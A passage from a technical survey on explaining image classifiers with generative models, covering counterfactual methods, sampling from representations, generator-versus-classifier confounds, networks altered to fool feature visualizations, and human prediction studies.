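3. The generator draws an image x′ from these coordinates.
4. The encoder and generator learn to make x′ resemble x in its pixels, its visual features and its latent code. Besides the usual adversarial loss, StylEx adds a classifier loss, KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x)), which is high if the classifier responds differently to the two images.

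AttFind then searches for coordinates that affect the classifier. For the class "dog", it takes images that the classifier labels as something else, raises and lowers each coordinate of each image, and records the change in the "dog" logit. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase, removes the images on which that coordinate had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. Removing these images helps it find features that matter only for some animals. AttFind also discards any coordinate that raises the logit in both directions on average.

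Lang and colleagues measured how often changing up to ten of the selected coordinates flipped the label. They compared StylEx against AttFind applied to a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Ordinary StyleGAN2 | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
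| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Including the classifier made almost no difference for faces, but it was essential for retinal images because the ordinary generator produced only healthy eyes. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates was rarely enough to flip the classifier's decision, but changing 40 flipped it for 94% of the images.

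In a user study, people watched two animations of the same coordinate changing, then picked which of two other animations showed that coordinate. They were right 98.3% of the time for perceived age, 96% for perceived gender, 93.3% for cats and dogs, and 91.6% for leaves. Guessing would give 50%. With coordinates from an earlier method, which selects them by how much their values differ between labels, people were right between 65% and 91% of the time. Other participants described each coordinate in one to four words, and all of them used "glasses" for the age classifier's top coordinate.

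These results show that people can recognize the features and that changing them alters the classifier's output. They are weaker evidence that the classifier uses the same features in photographs. Any pattern that reproduces the classifier's output lowers the classifier loss, so the generator could add a faint pattern alongside the visible change. For the leaves and retinas, Lang and colleagues point out that the top features match known signs of disease, so a faint pattern is less likely to be the whole explanation. Augustin and colleagues object that each new classifier needs its own GAN and that nobody had shown the method working on all of ImageNet.

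### Counterfactuals from a diffusion model

Augustin and colleagues used one diffusion model for many ImageNet classifiers. They add noise to a photograph up to the middle of the noise schedule, which preserves much of its layout, and then remove the noise under the classifier's guidance. The target network again receives the denoiser's estimate of the clean image. Each step moves the predicted mean in the direction

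0.1 g_c/‖g_c‖ − 0.15 g_d/‖g_d‖

where g_c is the gradient of the new class's log probability and g_d is the gradient of the distance from the original. Dividing each gradient by its length lets the same two weights work for different images and classifiers.

With ordinary classifiers, this still produced almost invisible changes, much like adversarial examples. To fix this, the method uses a second, robust classifier. If the robust classifier's gradient is more than 30 degrees from the target's, the method rotates it to exactly 30 degrees. Small steps in the resulting direction still raise the target's log probability, but the direction also has a component perpendicular to the target's gradient, which comes entirely from the robust classifier. The parallel and perpendicular components have relative lengths of cos 30° = 0.87 and sin 30° = 0.5.

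The images may show features that the robust helper classifier has learned and the target has not. At 15 degrees or less, visible features of the new class were often missing, which suggests that the helper contributes a lot to what people see. Augustin and colleagues tried three helpers, and the images varied about as much between helpers as between random starts. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the peculiarities of one helper, but robust classifiers may all have learned similar features. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) avoids the helper by pruning the target's own gradient and limiting changes to a region that another explanation method identifies as important.

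Twenty researchers in machine learning and related fields judged the images. They found meaningful features of the new class in 62.0% of the images, compared with 48.4% for a method that changes pixels directly and 38.7% for an earlier diffusion method. The earlier diffusion method's images looked realistic more often (52.2%, compared with 34.7%), partly because it sometimes left the photograph almost unchanged. The classifier being explained was itself robust and needed no helper, so the ratings don't measure how well the method explains ordinary classifiers.

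To produce counterfactuals for the class "bee" for two ordinary classifiers, the method added flowers but no bee, and the probability of "bee" rose. Pennisi and colleagues later got flowers from CaffeNet's "bee" unit with a different method. Augustin and colleagues found that flowers often take up far more of the training photographs than the bee does. Similarly, counterfactuals for "tench", a kind of fish, contained human hands and faces, because many of the training photographs show an angler holding the fish. These photographs explain how a classifier could have learned the association, but they don't show whether it would label a real photograph of flowers "bee".

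### Edits along one direction at a time

A realistic image can still be an adversarial example. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, 2025) argue that a classifier's output has small local irregularities even among natural images, and that a search for the smallest change that flips the decision is likely to exploit them. Their method, SCE, follows the gradient of a smoother copy of the classifier but stops only when the original classifier's decision changes. It also prevents each new counterfactual from repeating earlier changes, so if the first removes a bow tie, the next has to change something else, such as the hat.

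SCE has to send gradients through the diffusion model many times for each image. A newer method, DiDAE, needs none. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, trained a diffusion model to draw photographs from the representations of a frozen network, such as CLIP's image encoder. A sparse autoencoder supplies a dictionary of features, each with its own direction in this representation. For a photograph with representation z, DiDAE works as follows:

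1. An inversion procedure finds the noise from which the diffusion model, given z, would redraw the original photograph.
2. DiDAE changes the strength of one feature from c_k to the highest or lowest value found in a set of validation images, which gives z′ = z + (c_k′ − c_k)v_k, where v_k is the feature's direction.
3. The diffusion model draws a new image from z′ and the stored noise.
4. The classifier labels the new image, and CLIP encodes it again. The result is a verified flip only if the label has changed and the feature has moved in the intended direction.

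DiDAE first fits a linear approximation of the classifier, P(z) = w·z + b, to avoid generating thousands of useless images. Moving from z along v_k reaches the approximation's decision boundary after a step of −P(z)/(w·v_k). If that step would take it outside the range of the data, DiDAE skips the direction, as it would skip the beard in the earlier example.

The final check matters because the linear approximation can predict far more flips than the check confirms. One ImageNet classifier separated fireboats from lifeboats, and the researchers had selected its training photographs so that jets of water would predict "fireboat". The linear approximation predicted 444 flips for the water-jet direction, of which 92 passed the check. Another direction, which an automatic labelling method had named "hertfordshire", ranked second by predicted flips with 309, but only four passed.

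To test whether the counterfactuals reveal real faults, the researchers add the false ones to the training set with their original labels, train the classifier further, and measure how much this reduces its remaining error on balanced sets of real photographs. For a classifier of blond hair, DiDAE's counterfactuals removed 35.5% of the error and SCE's removed 23.4%, although the SCE figure comes from a single run. On synthetic images of squares, SCE did better, removing 90.6% of the error compared with DiDAE's 77.0%. SCE also flipped the decision on more faces in a way that carried over to other networks, but often by painting masks and textures on the faces. DiDAE's main advantage is speed. It produced about 14 faces per second, while SCE took about 50 seconds per face.

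DiDAE also found a possible shortcut that was previously unreported. The classifier was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs to separate freight cars from passenger cars, using features from DINOv3, another large vision network. One direction with 40 verified flips produced a view down a receding railway track. Some of these images contained no car, but the classifier still labelled them "freight car". Graffiti, which earlier work had identified as a misleading cue for this class, ranked just below the track view.

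The evidence from real photographs is limited. Among photographs with tracks, the classifier mislabelled one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars, so the tracks rarely cause an error. Further training raised the average accuracy over four groups (each class with and without tracks) from 96.4% to 97.2%. On these counts, correctly labelling the one mislabelled passenger car would by itself raise that average by about 1.5 percentage points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. The edits also often redrew the entire scene, making it hard to tell which part of the new image changed the label.

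The test on real photographs was more convincing for the fireboats. After further training, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on photographs without a water jet but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on those with one. We would expect this if the classifier had relied on the jet. However, the researchers had introduced that shortcut themselves, so the result is stronger evidence for the method than for any claim about ordinary classifiers.

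### Sampling what a representation leaves out

Counterfactuals show some of the changes that matter to a classifier. To find changes that don't matter, one can fix a layer's activations, z = Φ(x), and draw many images that produce them. These are samples from p(x|z), the probability of an image given its representation. If the samples show a dog in different poses, z doesn't determine the pose. A generator that inverts fc6 codes can't show this, because it returns only one image for each code. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) had already sampled several approximate reconstructions to explore a network's invariances, the changes that leave its activations the same.

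Features that stay the same across samples are harder to interpret, because the generative model can infer them from other features. Suppose an image's shape s and colour are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. If the network's representation records only shape, an accurate generative model draws the colour from a normal distribution with mean 0.9s and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The sampled colours then have a standard deviation of 0.44 instead of 1, even though the network has discarded colour. Similarly, if a network ignores colour, samples that match its representation of a school bus would still be mostly yellow.

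*Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) combines an autoencoder with an invertible network, which can run in either direction without losing information. Given z, the network t turns the autoencoder's code h into a vector v = t(h|z), and training makes v follow a standard normal distribution whatever z is. As a result, v describes only information about the image that z does not contain. To sample an image, one draws v from this distribution, computes h = t⁻¹(v|z) and decodes h.

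If h is a single number, the network can be as simple as t(h|z) = (h − m(z))/s(z). Up to a constant, the training loss is then

(h − m(z))²/(2s(z)²) + log s(z)

The average loss is lowest when m(z) and s(z) equal the mean and standard deviation of the codes of all images with representation z. A large s(z) means very different images share the same z.

Taking this variation into account also improves the images. For AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the samples had an FID of 23.6, compared with 25.2 for the older kind of inverse that returns a single image. For the final class probabilities, which constrain the image far less, the FIDs were 27.4 and 352.6.

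Rombach and colleagues also compared two versions of ResNet-50, an ordinary one and one trained on pictures with altered textures, using the layer just before the logits. When they gave the ordinary version a patch of an animal's texture, the samples showed whole animals of the right kind. When they gave it a picture with the animal's shape but another texture, the samples were unrecognizable. The version trained on altered textures recognized the shapes. The comparison supports earlier findings that ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture.

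### Diffusion models conditioned on a representation

*High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) instead uses a diffusion model, RCDM, which receives the representation of a photograph as an extra input at every denoising step. The network under study stays frozen and provides no gradients. Combining one representation with many different noise inputs produces many images. DiDAE uses the same kind of model but holds the noise fixed and changes the representation.

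Bordes and colleagues studied self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, and found that some layers keep more detail about a photograph than others. Training rewards similar outputs for altered copies of a photograph, such as crops and greyscale versions. It applies this reward to a small network called the projector, which researchers usually remove afterwards. Images sampled from the projector's output varied widely. Images sampled from the main network below it kept the animal's pose and size, the background colours, and whether the photograph was in colour, although many researchers had assumed that these networks discard the differences between altered copies.

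A separate measurement supports this difference. A simple classifier on top of the main network was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than one on top of the projector, so the projector evidently discarded useful information.

Later methods extend this approach to other kinds of representation. *FeatInv* (2025) conditions a diffusion model on a layer's complete feature maps, which record where in the image each feature occurs. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) instead trains networks to invert successive stages of a vision transformer. These networks return one reconstruction each, so they show what a stage preserves but not the range of images that the stage treats as the same.

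### Passing samples back through the network

Differences between samples are evidence about the network only if the samples share a representation. This is easy to check by encoding each sample with the original network and comparing the result with the z that produced it. For a classifier, one can also compare the class probabilities.

Bordes and colleagues encoded each sample and ranked the validation photographs by how close their representations were to the sample's. For the self-supervised networks, the original photograph had an average rank between 1.00 and 1.16, so it was nearly always the closest of 50,000. For a network trained with labels, the average rank was 5.65. Some of the variety in that network's samples may therefore come from an inaccurate diffusion model. But training with labels makes the representations of photographs in the same class more similar, and with 50 validation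 photographs per class, a tiny error could move the original down several places. Reporting the distances would help to separate these explanations.

This check detects samples that vary too much, but not ones that vary too little. A model that returned the original photograph would pass and make it seem that the network had discarded no information. One way to detect this is to find pairs of real photographs that differ visibly but have nearly the same representation. If the two photographs differ in pose, samples generated from that representation should also vary in pose.

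### One decision through both probes

Rombach and colleagues took a photograph that a ResNet-101 labelled "Siamese cat" and altered it slightly with an adversarial attack, which changed the label to "mountain lion". The altered image is a counterfactual close to the original, but people can hardly see the difference, so it doesn't show them what changed inside the network.

The second probe makes this visible. Rombach and colleagues computed v for the original photograph, which captures everything about it that a given layer leaves out. They kept this v and replaced the original representation with z*, the representation of the attacked photograph:

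x̄ = D(t⁻¹(v|z*))

where D is the decoder. Any difference from the original photograph should then come from the change in the representation. The pictures turned gradually into a mountain lion from earlier to later layers. The attack had therefore changed the deeper representation substantially and had not merely pushed the final score across a boundary. However, the decoder has learned to draw natural images, so it might draw a convincing mountain lion even from a representation unlike that of any photograph. Encoding the picture and comparing the result with z* would test this.

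FaceNet, a face recognition network, turns each face into a list of numbers, and similar lists indicate the same person. Rombach and colleagues drew 250 samples for each of 100 photographs from several of its layers. Pose varied more in samples from deeper layers, as one would hope, but people who wore glasses in the original photograph still wore them in samples from every layer. As with the yellow buses, the network may encode glasses directly, or it may encode other features that predict them.

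Edits can distinguish between these explanations. The researchers trained another invertible network to split the autoencoder's code into factors such as hair colour, smile and glasses. They replaced one factor at a time with another person's and measured how far FaceNet's output moved. The output was particularly sensitive to changes in glasses and gender, which supports the first explanation. However, they report average distances rather than changed decisions, and an edit to the glasses may also alter the eyes behind them. Comparing photographs of the same people with and without glasses would test whether glasses change the output enough for FaceNet to miss a match.

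## Do the images show the classifier or the generator?

A generated face may wear glasses because the target network responds to glasses, or because the generator tends to draw them on faces of that kind. Most synthetic images are ambiguous in this way. A strong prior makes them readable, but it can also fill in details that make no difference to the target network. A weak prior adds fewer such details, but the search then finds fooling images. A detail looks the same whichever network it came from, so researchers have to change one of the two networks and compare the results, or use real photographs.

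### Why one set of images can't settle the question

A sampler draws images in proportion to p(x)p(y|x), so the samples depend only on the product of the generator's prior and the classifier's probability. Multiplying the prior by any positive function k(x) and dividing the classifier's probability by k(x) leaves this product unchanged. So if both results are still valid probabilities, two very different pairs of networks produce identical samples.

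Suppose that 90% of the images sampled for "bee" contain a flower. For images that are otherwise alike, the odds of a flower in the samples equal its odds under the prior multiplied by the ratio

p("bee" | flower) / p("bee" | no flower)

At least three combinations give 90%:

| Source of the flowers | Share of flowers under the prior | Ratio for the classifier | Share of flowers in the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
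| Generator only | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| Both | 75% | 3 | 90% |
| Classifier only | 50% | 9 | 90% |

Changing the generator separates them. If a new generator drew flowers in half of its images, flowers would appear in 50%, 75% and 90% of the samples respectively.

Comparing the "bee" samples with images that the first generator draws without a classifier cannot replace using a second generator when features occur together. Suppose the first generator draws bees in 10% of its images, and puts flowers in 80% of the images with a bee and 20% of the others. If the classifier responds only to bees, 80% of the "bee" samples will still contain flowers, compared with 26% of the images drawn without the classifier.

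A large weight on the classifier causes a different error. If the sampler draws from p(x)p(y|x)^s, it raises the ratio in the table to the power s. With s = 10, a flower that makes the label only 1.2 times as probable appears in 86% of the samples if the generator alone draws flowers half the time. The classifier does respond to flowers, but much less than the images suggest.

### Changing the classifier and keeping the generator

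To find out how much of an image comes from the prior, Nguyen and colleagues kept the generator from DGN-AM and trained three new classifiers with CaffeNet's architecture. Each learned 2,000 classes. Half were the ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half contained ImageNet photographs altered in one of three ways:

- The first classifier's altered photographs were cut into quarters and rejoined in a random order.
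- The second's had their colour channels swapped, from red-green-blue to blue-red-green.
- The third's were blurred.

Images for the ordinary classes often showed whole objects with natural colours and sharp detail. Images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the classifier. This rules out one explanation of DGN-AM's tidy pictures, that the generator produces whole, sharp, naturally coloured objects whatever the target network has learned.

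The generator may still have a weaker influence. Every altered class had an ordinary counterpart, so the first classifier had to learn the difference between a whole brambling and a cut-up one. A unit that separates the two has to respond to layout, and its gradient will push the generator towards one or the other. CaffeNet's training did not require this distinction. If its "brambling" unit does not respond to layout, the gradient does not determine it, and the generator may produce a whole bird only because it was trained on photographs of whole birds. The experiment with school buses has the same weakness, because moving the standard views into a separate class required the network to distinguish them from other views.

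A stricter control would put whole and cut-up bramblings in the same class. This training would do little to make the classifier favour either kind, so if the synthetic images still consistently showed whole birds, the generator would be the likely cause.

The outcome also depends on the generator. Wang and Ponce cite the cut-up and recoloured images as evidence that the fc6 generator can draw things unlike its training photographs. BigGAN, the other generator in their experiments, is less flexible. When they used both to reconstruct random photographs, BigGAN tended to produce something object-like regardless of the photograph. Images from such a generator might show whole objects even if the classifier had learned to recognize cut-up ones. The 2016 control therefore doesn't extend to images from BigGAN or a diffusion model, each of which would need its own control.

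### Changing the generator and keeping the target

In the macaque experiments that Wang and Ponce published in 2026, each recording site in a monkey's visual cortex guided two searches at once, one through the fc6 generator and one through BigGAN. The fc6 generator tends to produce textures without complete objects, while BigGAN produces realistic pictures of single objects. The FID between generated images and ImageNet photographs was 197 for the fc6 generator and 10 for BigGAN. Images from the two searches were randomly interleaved within each session, so a change in recording quality would affect both equally. The analysis covers 154 sessions with two monkeys.

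The number of searches that significantly raised the response depended on the generator:

| Visual area | fc6 generator | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

Someone who had used only BigGAN might have concluded that the V1 neurons had no clear preference. The fc6 results show that they did, so a failed search may be due more to the generator than to the target.

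In posterior IT, where both generators worked about equally well, the final images could look very different. For one site, the fc6 generator produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass, and the site responded similarly to both. The bird's neck had a curved edge like that of the brown surface. The bird and the grass presumably came from BigGAN, and the curve is a better guess at what the neuron responds to. For another site, one search ended with a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and the other with a patchwork of colours that had an orange-red patch in the same place.

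Wang and Ponce also measured this similarity. They used features from AlexNet to estimate which parts of the images best predicted each site's responses, and compared the resulting maps for the two generators. The median correlation was 0.13 for maps from the same site and almost zero for maps from different sites. Some of this agreement may reflect the receptive field, the part of the view to which a neuron responds, because it covers the same part of both images.

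Comparing whole images gave an even smaller difference. Measured with another network's features, pairs from the same site had an average similarity of 0.414, and pairs from different sites had 0.397. The difference is statistically significant but only about a fifth of the standard deviation, so whether two images came from the same site barely predicts how similar they are by this measure. Most of an image's overall appearance evidently depends on the generator, at least with generators as different as these.

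Neurons could also respond to several unrelated things, and each generator might then produce images of a different one. Wang and Ponce consider shared local features more likely, and the maps give this view some support, but a correlation of 0.13 is consistent with both explanations.

The same comparison on artificial units had a different result. In every layer tested, including the final classification layer, the fc6 generator reached higher activations than the more realistic BigGAN, although the gap was smaller in the deepest layers. Wang and Ponce attribute the fc6 generator's advantage to a known tendency of image classifiers to rely on texture. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* suggests another possible reason.

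According to this 2019 paper, the fc6 generator learned from the features of a convolutional network, which may make it unusually easy to search its codes for images that activate units in similar networks. BigGAN also has a shorter code, with 256 numbers instead of 4,096. The two generators differ in architecture, training and code, and Wang and Ponce acknowledge that they can't tell which difference matters most.

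Two images can also produce equal responses but be processed differently. In posterior IT, neurons responded more strongly to the fc6 images between 50 and 90 milliseconds after the images appeared, and more strongly to the BigGAN images from about 110 milliseconds, but the averages over the whole response were nearly identical. A classifier has no such time course, but two images can excite the same unit through different units in earlier layers.

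### Networks altered to mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks to send synthetic and natural images along different routes. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's synthetic image without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images.

Their first construction, the fooling circuit, adds a unit A to a classifier called Inception-V1. Unit A responds to feathers in photographs, but its synthetic image shows a doughnut. The circuit uses an existing feather unit F, an existing doughnut unit D and a small added network E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With k a very large number, one can write the circuit as

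B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E = 1, so the large negative term sets B to zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E = 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The gradient then runs only through D, the doughnut unit, and the search produces an image of a doughnut. Replacing D with a filter that contains a fixed picture, such as the *Mona Lisa* the researchers used, makes the search produce that picture.

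The circuit works because E's task is easy. The searches started from random noise, and their images looked unlike photographs at every stage. E was right 99.49% of the time on new images. Adding circuits to every unit in the last layer lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The second construction needs no detector. It adds a term to a unit's output y:

y′ = y + ReLU(αw·x + βv·x + b)

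Here w is the unit's original filter, v is a filter perpendicular to it that holds the misleading pattern, and α and β set their strengths. The number b is so negative that the added term is zero for every training photograph. Activation maximization usually pushes a unit's activation well above what any photograph produces, and at those levels the added term becomes positive and dominates the search. Geirhos and colleagues made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same image, with no change in accuracy.

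Both constructions used a popular pixel-based method, which shifts, rotates and rescales the image during the search but has no learned generator. To fool a method with a generator, the fooling circuit would need a new detector for generated images. This detector would probably be easy to train for the fc6 generator, whose images are far from photographs as measured by FID, and should be harder to train for a good diffusion model. Someone who alters a network also can't prepare for a generator they don't know about, so an outside investigator has a reason to choose the generator late and keep the choice private.

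The second construction probably applies more directly to searches with a generator, because they also push responses beyond the natural range, as XDream did for the "goldfish" unit. Stopping the search at the highest response to a photograph would keep the added term at zero in the basic form of the construction. It wouldn't help against a version with a lower threshold, which the researchers used on a robust classifier and which reduced accuracy by 0.14 percentage points.

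Few people have a motive to alter a classifier in this way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to hide something from a regulator, and conclude that outside auditors shouldn't rely on such images. For ordinary networks, the constructions matter mainly as proof that such an image can be unrelated to a unit's behaviour on photographs.

### Comparing the routes through an ordinary network

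To look for the same problem in an unaltered Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues made ten synthetic images for each of ten randomly chosen classes. They then compared the activations that these images and real photographs produced in each layer. With r for the average rank correlation between the activations of two images, the normalized similarity is

(r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

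where r_synthetic compares synthetic images with photographs of the same class, r_same compares photographs within a class, and r_different compares photographs from different classes. A score of 1 means that a synthetic image of a cat resembles a photograph of a cat as much as two such photographs resemble each other. At 0, it resembles one no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

The score was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. So the synthetic images activated the right class unit mostly without producing the intermediate activations that photographs of the class produce. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain this, because even in a collection of photographs with no ImageNet classes, pictures of the same kind of thing produced more similar activations than the synthetic images did, except in the last few layers.

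The researchers conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs, which is a little too strong. A synthetic image is supposed to isolate what excites a unit, and leaving out everything else in a typical photograph would also lower the correlation across a whole layer. But the correlation is near zero in layers that respond to parts of objects, which would still be surprising for a good picture of a cat.

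Anyone with a generator can run this check, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for every new method. They list MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), a 2023 method for deeper networks, among the methods that have made synthetic images more appealing, but a more appealing image won't necessarily follow a more natural route through the network.

Generated images would probably score higher than pixel-based ones because they contain more natural textures and shapes, but a high score is weak evidence in their favour. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, although it wrongly suggests that the unit responds to cows. Geirhos and colleagues give this example themselves. The problem applies especially to generators, because they learn from photographs which things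 belong together, and one that copied a training photograph would pass perfectly.

### What a highest response leaves open

Even an image that takes the same route through the network as natural images shows a unit's response to only one input. Geirhos and colleagues treat understanding a unit as being able to predict its response f(x) to a new image x. They assume a perfect search that finds the images with the lowest and highest responses and reports both values. Always guessing the midpoint between these values gives an error of at most half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error.

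The proof is easy to follow when x is a single number between 0 and 1, and the unit's response is lowest, at 0, when x = 0 and highest, at 1, when x = 1. One possible unit's response stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1. Another's rises steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both units give the same two "images", but at x = 0.5 the first responds with 0 and the second with 1. Any single prediction for that point is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

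A guarantee is possible if the response is a very simple function, such as a straight line in one dimension. A limit on how fast the response can change helps only if the limit is low. It doesn't help to know that the response is piecewise linear, as in a ReLU network, or that it never decreases.

This argument also applies to generators, since it doesn't depend on how the search makes its images. If anything, a generator provides less information, because the search finds only the strongest response among the images the generator can produce. Many samples with their measured responses provide more information, but two functions can share ten peaks and still differ everywhere else. The highest-scoring photographs have the same limitation.

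The theorem concerns the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces such misleading units, and the best evidence on that comes from asking people to make predictions.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested this on channels throughout Inception-V1. Participants saw examples, either synthetic images or photographs, that excited a channel strongly and others that excited it least. They then picked which of two new photographs also excited it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

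In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% with photographs. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without examples, they did little better than chance. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic examples and 91% with photographs, and experts and laypeople did not differ significantly. Channels chosen for their clear synthetic images were not significantly easier than channels chosen at random.

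So synthetic images help, but less than photographs, which are easier to obtain. The task was also about as easy as possible, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range of responses. People might do much worse on photographs that produce moderate responses.

Photographs have an advantage when the question is about other photographs. If a channel responds to flowers, and most of the photographs that strongly activate it show bees on flowers, a person can choose correctly while believing that it detects bees. Covering part of a photograph makes it harder to choose correctly with such a mistaken belief. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two versions of each, covering a square of 90 by 90 pixels in a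 different place. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the version that activated the channel more.

Each of five groups had 50 online participants, who saw different examples:

| Examples | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, or other combinations and variants | 66% to 67% |

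The other groups saw a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. People did fairly well without any examples, perhaps because covering the main object is often a good guess. Synthetic images improved their performance by about seven percentage points, and photographs helped about as much. If synthetic images isolated the cause of a channel's response, as their supporters had claimed, they should have helped more than photographs.

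Neither study used a learned generator, so the percentages don't apply directly to DGN-AM, PPGN or DEXTER. With a generator, the two tasks might well give different results. Realistic bees on flowers could help people choose between whole photographs even if the generator had added the bees. In the covering task, the same images could lead people to cover the flower and leave the bee visible, so this task is the better test of whether a detail came from the prior. It also has a right answer that participants don't know in advance, unlike the ratings that online workers gave DEXTER's reports.

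Some units may be easier to interpret than others. Geirhos and colleagues used human interpretability scores for 84 units from a later study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models*. They started searches from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply each search changed direction. Units whose searches were straighter at first tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the score. The correlation was weaker when measured over the whole search, and another measure of straightness showed no relationship, so this is only a hint about which units to trust.

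### A checking procedure

These results suggest using synthetic images to find hypotheses, and other evidence to test them. For a feature such as the flowers in images for "bee", a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. **Learn the generator's habits.** Run the same search on a dozen unrelated units and, if possible, draw images without a target. A detail that keeps turning up probably comes from the generator, like the patch that appeared in the macaque experiments even without a neuron.
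2. **Vary the prior.** Repeat the search with several weights on the prior and at least one very different generator. Wang and Ponce recommend several generators for this reason. Look for local features that survive, since the overall scene may not. A feature that one generator can't draw will also disappear, so its absence from one set doesn't prove that the target ignores it.
3. **Run many separate chains.** If one chain in 20 ends at a particular facet, 20 independent chains have a 36% chance of missing it, and 60 have about a 5% chance. Successive images from one chain count for much less.
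4. **Include unfiltered samples.** Publish a random selection with the settings, as Nguyen and colleagues did with 120 DGN-AM images, and report how many images any filter removed. The number of steps matters too. For one figure, Geirhos and colleagues stopped some searches after 6 or 32 steps and others after 512, because those images looked best and no principled rule exists.
5. **Test the feature on real images.** Write down the prediction first, then collect photographs with and without the feature and run them through the target network.

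The last step needs photographs that separate the feature from whatever usually accompanies it. For the bees, that means four groups, chosen without looking at the classifier's output and matched as closely as possible in other respects. Suppose the average "bee" logits are:

| | Flower | No flower |
|---|---|---|
| Bee | 14 | 11 |
| No bee | 8 | 3 |

A flower raises the logit by 3 when there is a bee and by 5 when there isn't. A bee raises it by 6 when there is a flower and by 8 when there isn't, so this classifier uses both but relies more on the bee. Covering the flower in photographs from the first group should lower the logit more than covering a piece of background of the same size.

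If flowers make no difference in the photographs, the generator probably added them. Alternatively, the unit may respond to flowers only at activations that no photograph reaches. One way to help tell these explanations apart is to repeat the search with the activation kept within the range that real photographs produce, and check whether the flowers still appear.
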